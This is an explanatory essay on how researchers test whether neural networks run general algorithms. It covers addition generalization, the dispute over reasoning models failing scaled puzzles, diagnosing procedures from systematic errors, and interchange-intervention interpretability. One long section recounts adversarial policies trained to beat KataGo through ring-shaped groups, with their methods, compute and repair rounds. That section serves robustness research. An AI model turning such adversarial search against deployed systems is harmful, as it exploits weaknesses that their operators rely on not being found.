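The short-sighted adder's accuracy also declines smoothly, to about 64% at 1,000 digits. An adder that uses the correct algorithm but makes errors on 0.045% of digits would produce nearly the same curve, so a smooth decline doesn't prove that a network runs a general algorithm. Sums built to contain long carry chains can distinguish the two, because the short-sighted adder gets all of them wrong, while the error-prone adder still gets about 98% right at 50 digits.

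Zhou and colleagues made addition easier by labelling the digits, so that the network could find matching pairs without calculating positions. With the labels, networks generalized to longer random sums whether they wrote the answer from left to right or from right to left. On sums with the longest possible carry chains, such as 381 + 619, most of the right-to-left networks still got 50-digit sums right if their training had included sums of more than 40 digits. The left-to-right networks didn't generalize to these sums at all.

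The difference makes sense because a network that writes from right to left can work out each carry from the digits it has just processed, while one that writes from left to right needs to know about every carry before it writes the first digit. The left-to-right networks had presumably learned a method that works for short chains of carries. When the researchers made long and short chains equally common in the training data, left-to-right networks passed the harder test too.

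An investigator who suspects a shortcut can write it as a program and run it on the planned test. If the program does well, the test can't rule the shortcut out. This only works for shortcuts someone has thought of, and finding the others requires searching for failures.

### The dispute over puzzle complexity

These issues all came up in a public argument about *reasoning models*, language models trained to write out long working before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., June 2025), a paper from Apple, tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. Every model did well on small puzzles, but accuracy fell to almost zero beyond some size. Near that size, the models also began to write less working, although they were well under their output limit. The paper concluded that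 the models had failed to develop problem-solving abilities that generalize.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, argued that the experiments were at fault. The clearest error concerned River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also present. This puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, but the researchers had counted these cases as failures. Lawsen also pointed out that long Tower of Hanoi solutions might exceed the models' output limits, and that some models said they were stopping to avoid a long answer. When he asked for a short program to solve the 15-disk puzzle, several models wrote a correct one, although he acknowledged running too few trials for firm statistics.

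Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They stood by their results on the rest, and I think the output-limit objection is weak for those puzzles.

A 12-disk solution would fit within 64,000 tokens at Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, and he accepted that most models collapsed before nine disks. The models also made illegal or wrong moves long before they reached the token limit. With ten disks, the first mistake typically came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves.

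Lawsen also raised a more serious alternative, that errors accumulate, but a constant error rate doesn't fit the Tower of Hanoi results well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If "nearly perfect" means 95%, its error rate was about 0.17% per move, and at that rate it should have solved about two-thirds of the eight-disk puzzles. But almost none of the eight-disk solutions it tried in its working were correct.

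The same model made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but got past move 100 with 10. This is odd because the first 1,023 moves of the shortest 12-disk solution are exactly the 10-disk solution. The model didn't have to take the shortest route, and there were only 25 samples per puzzle size. Still, the larger puzzle seems to have made the same early moves harder, which wouldn't happen if the model reliably executed the standard procedure. Heuristics tuned to familiar sizes could explain this, and so could a tendency to work less carefully when the answer will be long.

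Two further experiments by Shojaee and colleagues are harder to interpret. In one, they set DeepSeek-R1's *temperature* (how randomly it picks each token) to zero, and the collapse remained. This rules out random token choice as the cause, but a model can make mistakes without any randomness. In the other, they put the solution algorithm in the prompt, which barely helped, so the models had trouble carrying out the steps, not only finding them. This also limits what Lawsen's program test can show, since a model may recall a famous program that it cannot reliably execute by itself.

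In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro and found evidence for both sides. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long, and the model still struggled at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, however, it succeeded with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat.

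Size was not the main difficulty in River Crossing. With a boat for four, the solver can move 100 pairs in 197 crossings by repeatedly sending two pairs across and having one pair bring the boat back. With a boat for three, the solver has to split up pairs, and even a short solution can require a search for a safe order. Success at 100 pairs is therefore weaker evidence of general problem-solving than it appears, because a long solution can be a simple loop.

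The dispute continues with newer models. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and four other models on nine puzzles and again found abrupt drops in accuracy, often of more than 50%. They reason that a true algorithm would degrade gradually, so abrupt drops indicate heuristics. But an abrupt drop alone can't distinguish the two. Their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi raises the accuracy per move to the power 2ⁿ − 1, where n is the number of disks, so a correct method with occasional slips would also show an abrupt drop.

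Koplow and colleagues tested more recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on a different task. A hidden formula combines many small logical terms, and the model receives the first *g* terms along with 32 examples of inputs and outputs. It has to work out the effect of the known terms on each example, cancel it, and identify the next term from 220 possibilities. To check whether shortcuts could solve the task, the researchers simulated solvers that ignored some of the information. None of these solvers succeeded with 31 or more known terms.

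| Known terms | Sol, no tools | Opus, no tools | Sol, running code | Opus, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

A constant error rate per step could account for much of the decline when the models work without tools. Cancelling 127 terms takes about 8.5 times as much work as cancelling 15, so a model that succeeds 3% of the time on the larger problem should succeed about 66% of the time on the smaller one. Opus's success rate on the smaller problem was close to 66%, and Sol's was higher, though Sol had only ten trials.

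The models' scores hardly fell when they could use code. In that setting, the model writes a general algorithm and an ordinary computer runs it, so the score reflects both together, not the network alone. Koplow and colleagues showed how much the execution matters with two smaller Qwen3 models. They left in each model's context a program that had just worked, turned off the model's ability to run code, and asked for the next term. Both models did no better than guessing, even after three chances to revise their answers.

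## Inferring the procedure from systematic errors

An accuracy score counts the wrong answers but doesn't record what they were. Every correct way of adding gives 632 for 347 + 285, so a right answer provides little evidence about which method produced it. Faulty methods give different wrong answers, so an investigator can sometimes infer the procedure from the errors.

### Faulty procedures in children's arithmetic

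The approach comes from research on schoolchildren. *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (Brown and Burton, 1978) describes a computer system that looked for the causes of pupils' mistakes. Brown and Burton tried it on 1,300 pupils and 20,000 test items. They called a small, consistent fault in a pupil's procedure a *bug*, as in a computer program.

*Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a pupil who answered 1,345 to 328 + 917 and 1,141 to 989 + 52, both 100 too high. The pupil carried correctly but never reset the carry to zero, so a 1 from the units column was counted again in the hundreds. A child who keeps track of carries on their fingers could make this error by forgetting to fold the fingers back. Another pupil usually wrote down the carry and left out the units digit when a column came to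 ten or more, but his teacher believed for much of the school year that his mistakes were random. The same error led him to answer 3,191 to a word problem whose answer was 4,803, and the teacher concluded that he had trouble with word problems too.

To find such bugs automatically, the researchers split subtraction into small procedures, such as borrowing from the next column, and wrote two or three faulty versions of each. The program replaced correct procedures with faulty ones, alone or in combination, until it reproduced the pupil's answers. For 15,300 − 9,522, which is 5,778, simple bugs produce about 25 different wrong answers. For example, always taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column gives 14,222.

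Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, attribute a bug to a pupil only if it accounts for the pupil's answers on an entire test, including the exact digits of the wrong ones. They distinguish bugs from *slips*, in which the pupil does something unintended. A network can likewise follow a faulty procedure consistently or follow a sound one with some noise.

Errors can also look inconsistent even when the underlying procedure is stable. A pupil who has never learned to borrow from a zero gets stuck there and improvises, perhaps differently each time. *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)* quotes VanLehn's 1990 explanation that pupils shift between bugs for this reason. This may partly explain why diagnosis often failed. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, report that programs of this kind could not diagnose about half of the children.

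### Comparing procedures by their errors

The table shows what five faulty procedures give for two sums that differ only in whether the units column produces a carry.

| Procedure | 347 + 285 (correct: 632) | 341 + 285 (correct: 626) |
|---|---|---|
| Drops every carry | 522 | 526 |
| Drops only the units carry | 622 | 626 |
| Never resets the carry | 732 | 626 |
| Writes the carry in place of the units digit | 511 | 516 |
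| Combines a rough magnitude with a correct last digit | 622 or 642 | 616 or 636 |

An answer of 522 suggests that the network dropped every carry. An answer of 622 could come from dropping the units carry or from a rough magnitude that is off by ten. An answer of 642 would favor the rough magnitude, because dropping a carry can never make the result too high. The second sum also helps distinguish the two explanations, because it has no units carry to drop.

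With many errors, an investigator can compare two hypotheses, A and B, by a *likelihood ratio*. For each error *e*, this takes the probability of that error under A and divides it by the probability under B. If the errors are independent, the ratios multiply:

LR = P(*e*₁|A)/P(*e*₁|B) × P(*e*₂|A)/P(*e*₂|B) × …

Suppose procedure A adds column by column but sometimes loses the units carry, while procedure B combines a rough estimate of the sum's magnitude with a correct last digit. In this invented example, on sums with a units carry, 90% of A's errors are exactly ten too low and 1% are exactly ten too high, while 45% of B's errors fall in each group. An answer that is ten too low then favours A by 2 to 1, and one that is ten too high favours B by 45 to 1. Ten errors that are all ten too low favour A by 1,024 to 1. If one of the ten is instead ten too high, the ratio falls to about 11 to 1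 in favour of A, and if two are, it becomes about 8 to 1 in favour of B.

If A had allowed no answers that were ten too high, a single such error would have ruled it out. Each hypothesis therefore needs some allowance for slips, such as A's 1%, preferably fixed before anyone looks at the data. The ratio also compares only the hypotheses that someone has written down, and an unlisted one may fit better. For example, with eight errors too low and two too high, a column adder that loses the units carry in 80% of its errors and counts it twice in 10% would be favored over B by about 5 to 1.

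### Digit errors in language models

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, used error patterns to test whether language models add by manipulating magnitudes. If a model represented each number as a single noisy quantity, its wrong answers should be close to the right one. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, its wrong answers should be numbers like 831 or 834.

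On 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last. This is surprising because the model receives each of these numbers as one token, not as separate digits. The model also compared pairs of numbers that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171. Its accuracy was 94% when the units differed, 97% when the tens differed and 92% when the hundreds differed, so numbers that were close in value weren't especially hard to tell apart.

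Errors of exactly ten are evidence against the model representing the sum as a single noisy magnitude, but they don't show that it adds column by column. The bag of heuristics for 347 + 285 could also give an answer that is off by exactly ten if its last rule were missing.

Levy and Geva also used *probes*, simple functions trained to read a value from the model's internal activity. These recovered every digit of a number about 91% of the time, but recovered the number as a single value less than 1% of the time. When Levy and Geva altered the internal state to change one digit by five, the model produced exactly the intended number in only 10% to 15% of cases. This partial success suggests that the model uses the digit representations, perhaps alongside others.

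*AI-rithmetic* (2026) examined long additions by three 2025 models, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found two common types of error. In a misalignment error, the model shifts one of the numbers, as if it were adding 347 to 2,850 instead of 285. In a *close carry* error, two digits add up to 9 and the model carries, or they add up to 10 and it fails to carry. Together, these made up 87.9% of Claude's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini's.

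A column adder that lost carries at random would lose them as often on 9 + 8 as on 5 + 5. Errors concentrated at column sums of 9 and 10 suggest that the models determine whether to carry from something like an imprecise estimate of the sum. Their method may therefore resemble column addition overall but use a heuristic for one step. *AI-rithmetic* found that close carry errors were largely independent of each other, as in the per-step error model, except that only the borderline columns count as steps. A long sum with no close carries would avoid these errors.

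An error of 1 in a single digit can have more than one explanation. A model that drops the carry from the units column answers 347 + 285 with 622 instead of 632, but so does a model that carries correctly and takes 4 + 8 to be 11. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) treats a digit that is one too low as a lost carry and one that is one too high as an invented carry, which assumes that the model has the column sum right. The researchers used a probe to check whether the correct column sum was still present inside the model. Where it was, the internal state lay near the boundary between two neighbouring digits. The other errors were scattered more widely, which suggests a different cause.

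Findings about addition may not extend to other operations. *Close enough?* (2026) cites earlier work on ten-digit addition in which errors were often off by one and occurred mostly when the total from the columns to the right was close to the point where the carry changes. In two-digit multiplication by two small Qwen3.5 models, *Close enough?* found a different pattern in the lower columns, especially the tens. Multiplication produces larger and more variable carries than addition.

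### Shift ciphers

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested language models on these ciphers because some shifts are far more common online than others. Rot-13 is the most common because internet forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions.

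This can separate memorization from calculation. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) predicted how accuracy would depend on the shift. An exact algorithm would get every shift right, and memorization would do best on the common ones. A noisy procedure that moves one letter at a time would get worse as the number of steps grows. Since a decoder can go forwards or backwards, a shift of *k* needs the smaller of *k* and 26 − *k* steps, which makes 13 the hardest.

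GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B all showed a mixture. When GPT-4 wrote out its working letter by letter, its accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, as expected from the noisy procedure. But accuracy also jumped at a shift of 13. In a statistical model with several factors, accuracy depended separately on the number of steps, how common the shift was and how probable the decoded word was.

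When the shift *k* was between 20 and 23, GPT-4 often got individual letters wrong by giving the letter for a shift of 26 − *k*. At a shift of 20, for example, it would move a letter back by 6 instead of forward by 6, as if it had taken the shorter route around the alphabet but in the wrong direction.

Prabhakar and colleagues also compared the letters in GPT-4's working with its final answers, using 100 common words and 100 nonsense words for each shift:

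| Working and final answer | Common, rot-4 | Common, rot-13 | Nonsense, rot-4 | Nonsense, rot-13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 19 | 15 | 7 | 7 |
| Working right, answer wrong | 7 | 1 | 14 | 9 |
| Working wrong, answer right | 34 | 55 | 1 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 29 | 78 | 65 |

For common words, GPT-4's working was right 26 times with rot-4 and 16 times with rot-13, but its final answer was right 53 times with rot-4 and 70 times with rot-13. The working was somewhat less accurate with rot-13, as expected from a noisy procedure, since rot-13 needs more steps. The final answers were more accurate with rot-13, which is the more familiar shift. GPT-4 could apparently correct faulty working by guessing a likely word or by recalling rot-13 directly, which a score based only on final answers would hide.

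The decline in accuracy with the number of steps does not strongly support a general algorithm. A network with separate rules for turning *b* into *a*, *c* into *b* and so on, and a limited ability to chain them, would show a similar decline. Such a chain might stop working beyond a certain length.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) reports a similar bias toward familiar cases in GPT-4o. When free to choose how to answer, the model solved 82% of real-word ciphers at a shift of 3, 40% at 6 and 34% at 9. Since a shift of 3 is both more common than the others and takes fewer steps, these scores alone can't distinguish memorization from a noisy procedure. On nonsense words, accuracy was 16%, 20% and 18%, so it didn't decline as the shift grew, although the samples were small. When asked to write a table of letter substitutions before answering, GPT-4o almost always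 produced a valid one, and every valid table was correct. But only 2% of its answers at a shift of 9 were correct, so it could write out the substitutions but not apply them reliably.

*CipherBank* (2025) covers harder ciphers and includes the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On two of the ciphers, including Vigenère, in which the shift varies from letter to letter, every model made many errors when decoding names. This would be consistent with the models relying on probable words, since names are hard to guess from context, but the errors could also occur because these ciphers are harder to work through.

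### Too few errors, or the wrong ones

Error analysis gets harder as models improve. A model that gets one sum in 10,000 wrong produces only about 100 errors in a million attempts. Levy and Geva had to give GPT-4o sums of 15 numbers because it made too few mistakes on shorter ones. Harder inputs produce more errors, but the model may handle them differently, so the errors may not reveal how it gets easy inputs right.

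The choice of inputs also determines which errors can appear. Brown and colleagues built a game in which teachers had to diagnose a simulated pupil. One team saw the answer 13 for 17 + 5 and guessed that the pupil was adding the carry to the units digit, since 7 + 5 is 12 and 1 + 2 is 3. They tried 18 + 6 and 43 + 79, got 15 and 23 as their rule predicted, and decided they had found the bug. The program then tested them on 21 + 39, for which their rule gives 51 but the pupil answered 15. Adding all the digits regardless of column fits all four answers. The team had chosen sums too similar to the original example to distinguish the two rules.

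Tests of language models can go wrong in the same way. *AI-rithmetic* found that misalignment errors often rise and fall periodically with the length of the numbers, probably because some models read several digits as one token. A test that used a single length could therefore find many of these errors or almost none. Close carries are also easy to miss. Only 19% of random digit pairs add up to 9 or 10, so about half of random three-digit sums contain no such pair.

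## Searching for counterexamples in strong systems

An investigator can only analyse errors that turn up in testing, and a strong system may produce none. If a network's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* random tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*. So after 1,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

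This bound holds only for the task distribution the tests were drawn from. For example, a network might add any two 20-digit numbers correctly unless they are equal. Two random 20-digit numbers are equal about once in 10²⁰ draws, so a billion random tests would almost certainly reveal no failures, and the bound of three failures in a billion would be correct. But the network would fail every time someone used it to double a 20-digit number by adding it to itself.

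Constructed carry chains can expose a shortcut that an investigator already suspects. *Adversarial search* uses an optimization procedure to look for inputs that make the system fail, so it can also find failures that nobody suspects. The investigator has to decide what the procedure maximizes, what access it has to the system and how much computation it may use. If the procedure has access to the weights, it can calculate which small changes to an input would increase the error; otherwise it has to try inputs and observe the outputs.

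### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

The board game Go provides a well-documented example. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, combines a neural network with a tree search. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) explains that the network steers the search towards better moves and estimates who is winning, so the search doesn't have to try every move or play each line to the end. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits* per move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits.

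Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. An untrained adversary would have lost every game against the full-strength program, so it first played an early version of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

The first adversary found a trick with passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo without search would pass while it was behind under the scoring rules in use. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule, and the adversary then lost all of its games. When they repeated the search against the patched program, they found a much more serious weakness. This second search took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work for one V100 graphics processor), or about 14% of their estimate for KataGo's own training. The resulting adversary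 also beat KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary isn't good at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level on a public server. It was choosing its moves as if its human opponents were KataGo, which may have weakened its play, though Wang and colleagues doubt this made much difference. A program that loses to novices but beats KataGo must be exploiting something specific about KataGo.

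### Rings of stones

The adversary first builds a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then gradually encloses the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. A human player could usually save the ring easily by capturing the small group inside it.

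People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned it from the adversary's games. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reported that he won 14 of 15 games, without computer help during play, against the strongest KataGo bot then available on the server. He also beat the bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage. The attack is therefore a general strategy that doesn't depend on one exact sequence of moves.

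David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that the network may misjudge ring-shaped groups because it estimates a group's safety by passing information about liberties from stone to stone. If the group has branches but no loop, each liberty counts once. In a ring, the information can return to where it started, and the network can't distinguish it from new information. It might then count three liberties as six, then nine. If this explanation is right, KataGo's method is a general algorithm for groups without loops, but only a heuristic for Go as a whole.

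Wang and colleagues tested part of this idea with pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two. The change broke the ring but didn't affect the best move or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently. A few groups of activations in layer 26 also changed sharply, but not when the researchers made a similar swap in a ring that was already broken.

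This is good evidence that the ring itself matters, but it doesn't confirm the double counting. KataGo also receives liberty counts from a hand-written routine, so miscounting current liberties probably isn't the whole explanation.

### Is a concept missing?

The layer 26 result shows that something in KataGo responds to rings, so we can't conclude that it lacks a concept that beginners have. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) therefore goes too far when it says that the best Go programs fail to represent cyclic shapes. A more careful claim is that KataGo has no general rule for judging whether a ring is safe, although this too has competing explanations.

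One possible explanation for the losses is that the network judges positions well and the search is at fault. But the network lost every game when it played without search, which counts against this. More search helped. In ten positions where KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight with 500,000. But against an adversary trained on deeper search, the losing move tended to come earlier, about eight moves before the capture instead of six. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, even a billion visits didn't produce a winning move. Since the network guides the search, its misjudgement can steer the search away from the moves that would correct it.

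Another possibility is that KataGo has the right procedure but too few layers to complete it on a large group. Its network is *convolutional*, which means that each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points, so information from the far side of a ring takes many layers to arrive. But breaking a ring open increases the maximum distance that information must travel along its stones. If distance were the only problem, broken rings should be at least as hard to judge as closed ones.

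Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program around a transformer, which can connect distant points in a single layer. It reached roughly top-human strength with 32,768 visits. The original adversary still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits without further training, and a retrained adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Convolution is therefore not the cause of the vulnerability, though the researchers acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might do better.

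The third explanation is that rings are rare. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and ordinary games seldom contain rings, which probably explains why the flaw survived training. Rarity alone wouldn't make a general algorithm fail, because such an algorithm doesn't need practice on each kind of input. But we still don't know whether KataGo could have learned a rule that covers every ring if it had seen a few more examples.

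### Repairing the flaw and searching again

An investigator can test whether a system learns a general rule from counterexamples by training it on them and then searching for new ones. If it did learn a general rule, the new search should find no more failures of the same kind, but if it learned only the examples and their close relatives, the search should find new variants. The new search is essential because the retrained system will usually pass a test on the old counterexamples either way.

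Wu began the repair in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 6% of games against the network alone and none of 400 when KataGo used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it started winning again with rings in a different part of the board.

Tseng and colleagues then found two new attacks on KataGo's December 2023 network. One was a ring attack, and the other was an unrelated attack in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. After Wu added positions from both to the training, the ring attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3% and the other's fell from 91% to 0%. Another search then produced an adversary that used larger, oblong rings and won 75% of games.

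| KataGo network | Training of the new adversary, GPU-days | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with deeper search |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | 2,223, from scratch | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | 1,155 more | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 1,098 more | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 293 more | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

Each of the last three rows involves a different adversary, so the rising win rates don't mean that KataGo was getting worse. They do show that the repair hadn't extended to all rings by May 2024. The experiment didn't cover the larger networks that KataGo began releasing that month.

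Less than 1% of training games may have been too small a share, so Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence in which KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary. Each version learned to beat the adversaries it had met, usually more than 95% of the time when given enough search. But the last adversary won 59% of games against the final version at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The adversaries in all nine rounds used rings, which differed in size, location and the shape of the group inside. These differences hardly matter to a human defender.

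These adversaries descended from one that already used rings, which may explain why they found more of them. To check this, the researchers started another adversary from an early version that didn't use rings. It also developed a ring attack, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits after less than 5% as much training as the defended program. At 4,096 visits, however, it won only 4%, so the defence provided some protection.

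These results fit a collection of partial rules for rings better than a general rule that only lacked examples. They don't show that KataGo could never learn the general rule. Defending against a known attack took relatively little computation. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues think a large and varied enough set of attacks might still solve the problem.

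### What makes a counterexample fair

Nobody can compute perfect play in Go, so every Go program has weaknesses, and a long enough search will find some of them. A stronger program would also beat KataGo, without revealing anything unusual about how KataGo plays. A report of a failure therefore needs to include how much compute the search used. A copy of a program wins half its games against the original, so an attacker with as much compute as the original training used can always reach 50%. The 75% win rate against the May 2024 network is impressive because the adversary's entire training, including the earlier stages, used only 9% as much compute as KataGo's.

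The attack on the transformer looks weaker by this measure. Training the adversary took more than four times as much compute in total as training the transformer, although most of it was used in the earlier work on KataGo. The adversary's strategy is still informative, because it resembles the other ring attacks and a human expert can repeat it.

How natural the inputs are also matters. Wang and colleagues hand-built a board position in which Black can always win by following a simple rule, yet KataGo loses 40% of the time as Black when it plays against itself. Such a position is very unlikely to arise in a real game. The ring attack, by contrast, uses only legal moves from the normal starting position, and KataGo itself places the stones that form the ring. The passing trick falls in between. It relies on computer scoring rules, which leave on the board stones that human players would agree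 to remove, but KataGo was trained and tested under those rules.

Tseng and colleagues propose a standard that doesn't require perfection. A system isn't *human-robust* if a person of ordinary skill, without the benefit of hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do much better when asked to take over by an observer who knows where the system will go wrong. None of the Go programs they tested met this standard, since an amateur can defend against the attacks almost every time. A mistake that any strong player might make in a complicated position wouldn't count against a program in the same way.

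A search that finds no counterexample is harder to interpret than one that does. It doesn't provide a bound like 3/*n*, because its inputs aren't random draws from the task distribution, and the optimizer can get stuck even when counterexamples exist. The original adversary performed poorly against KataGo with search until about 90% of the way through its training steps. Anyone who had stopped training it before then would have concluded that a moderate amount of search was enough to protect KataGo.

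## Matching a network to a written algorithm by swapping activations

Two methods can give the same answers, including the same errors, and still differ in their intermediate steps. To test those steps, an investigator can write down a candidate algorithm, look for where the network stores each intermediate value, and check whether replacing a stored value changes the output as it would in the algorithm.

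### The procedure

Suppose the candidate is column addition and the intermediate value is the carry from the units column.

1. Write the algorithm as a *causal graph*, with a node for each variable and arrows to the variables calculated from it. Here, arrows lead from the two units digits to the carry, and from the carry and the tens digits to the rest of the answer.
2. Choose a *site* for the carry, such as the residual stream at one position after one layer. The *alignment map* is the function that says which part of the network's internal state stands for which variable.
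3. Pick a *base* input and a *source* input. Let the base be 341 + 285 = 626, which has no units carry, and the source 148 + 236 = 384, which has one.
4. Use activation patching to run the network on the base with the site's activation from the source.
5. Make the same swap in the algorithm. The units column still gives 6, but the tens column becomes 4 + 8 + 1, so the predicted answer is 636.
6. Compare the two answers.

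This is an interchange intervention. The predicted answer, 636, is wrong for both sums, which makes the test demanding. The network would still answer 626 if the site did not affect the answer, and 384 if the site held the whole sum.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) argued for inserting activations the network computes on real inputs, because the algorithm then determines what each value stands for. An investigator could insert an arbitrary number instead, but nobody would know what that number should mean.

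Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, state the underlying condition generally. If the algorithm is a correct simplified description of the network, then intervening in the network and translating the result into the algorithm's variables gives the same answer as translating first and then intervening in the algorithm. They add that researchers use several related versions of this condition and haven't agreed on when to use each.

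### Scoring the swaps

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. For a variable *X* and a set *D* of pairs, each with a base *b* and a source *s*,

IIA = (1/|*D*|) × Σ 1[*N*(*b*; site ← *s*) = *A*(*b*; *X* ← *s*)]

The sum runs over all pairs in *D*. *N* is the network's output on the base after the site receives its activation from the source, and *A* is the algorithm's output after the same swap of *X*. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score on every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and the algorithm. In practice, researchers can measure agreement only on the pairs they try.

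A score below 100% is hard to interpret without a baseline. Two random digits produce a carry 45% of the time, so two random sums have the same units carry 50.5% of the time (0.45² + 0.55²). In those cases the algorithm's output stays the same after the swap, so a site with no role in addition would get an IIA of about 50% on random pairs. It would get 0% if the investigator used only pairs with different carries.

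### Finding the site with a learned rotation

A low score may mean that the algorithm is wrong or that the investigator tested the wrong sites. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes this as a clear limitation of early versions of the method, in which researchers had to choose by hand which sites to test.

The right place may not be a neuron or a group of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that computes "*p* and *q*". The network treats the two inputs, each 0 or 1, as a point on a plane and rotates it by 20°. The coordinates of the rotated point are the activations of two neurons, and the network answers "true" if these activations add up to more than 1.8.

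The network is always right, but its first neuron doesn't hold *p*. When the base is *p* = 0, *q* = 1 and the source is *p* = 1, *q* = 1, the algorithm gives "true" with the source's *p*. But swapping the first neuron gives activations of 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the network answers "false". Rotating the axes back by 20° before the swap fixes this, because the new axes hold exactly *p* and *q*. Even without the rotation, the first neuron passes every other swap, which is 15 of the 16 possible, an IIA of 94%.

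*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds such a rotation automatically. The investigator chooses a layer, a position in the text and a number of dimensions. The procedure rotates the internal state, swaps the chosen dimensions between source and base, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. It then gradually adjusts the rotation, keeping the network's weights fixed, to bring the network's outputs closer to the algorithm's predictions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that DAS also sets aside a leftover subspace for activity that doesn't matter to the algorithm. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version, Boundless DAS, which also learns the number of dimensions.

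Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and outputs true if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The candidate algorithm checks each pair for equality, then compares the two results. DAS found sites for both equality checks in the first layer with an IIA of 1.00, while a search through groups of neurons reached only 0.60. The researchers reported the best of three runs and measured IIA on the same data they used to fit the rotation, so these figures may be somewhat too high.

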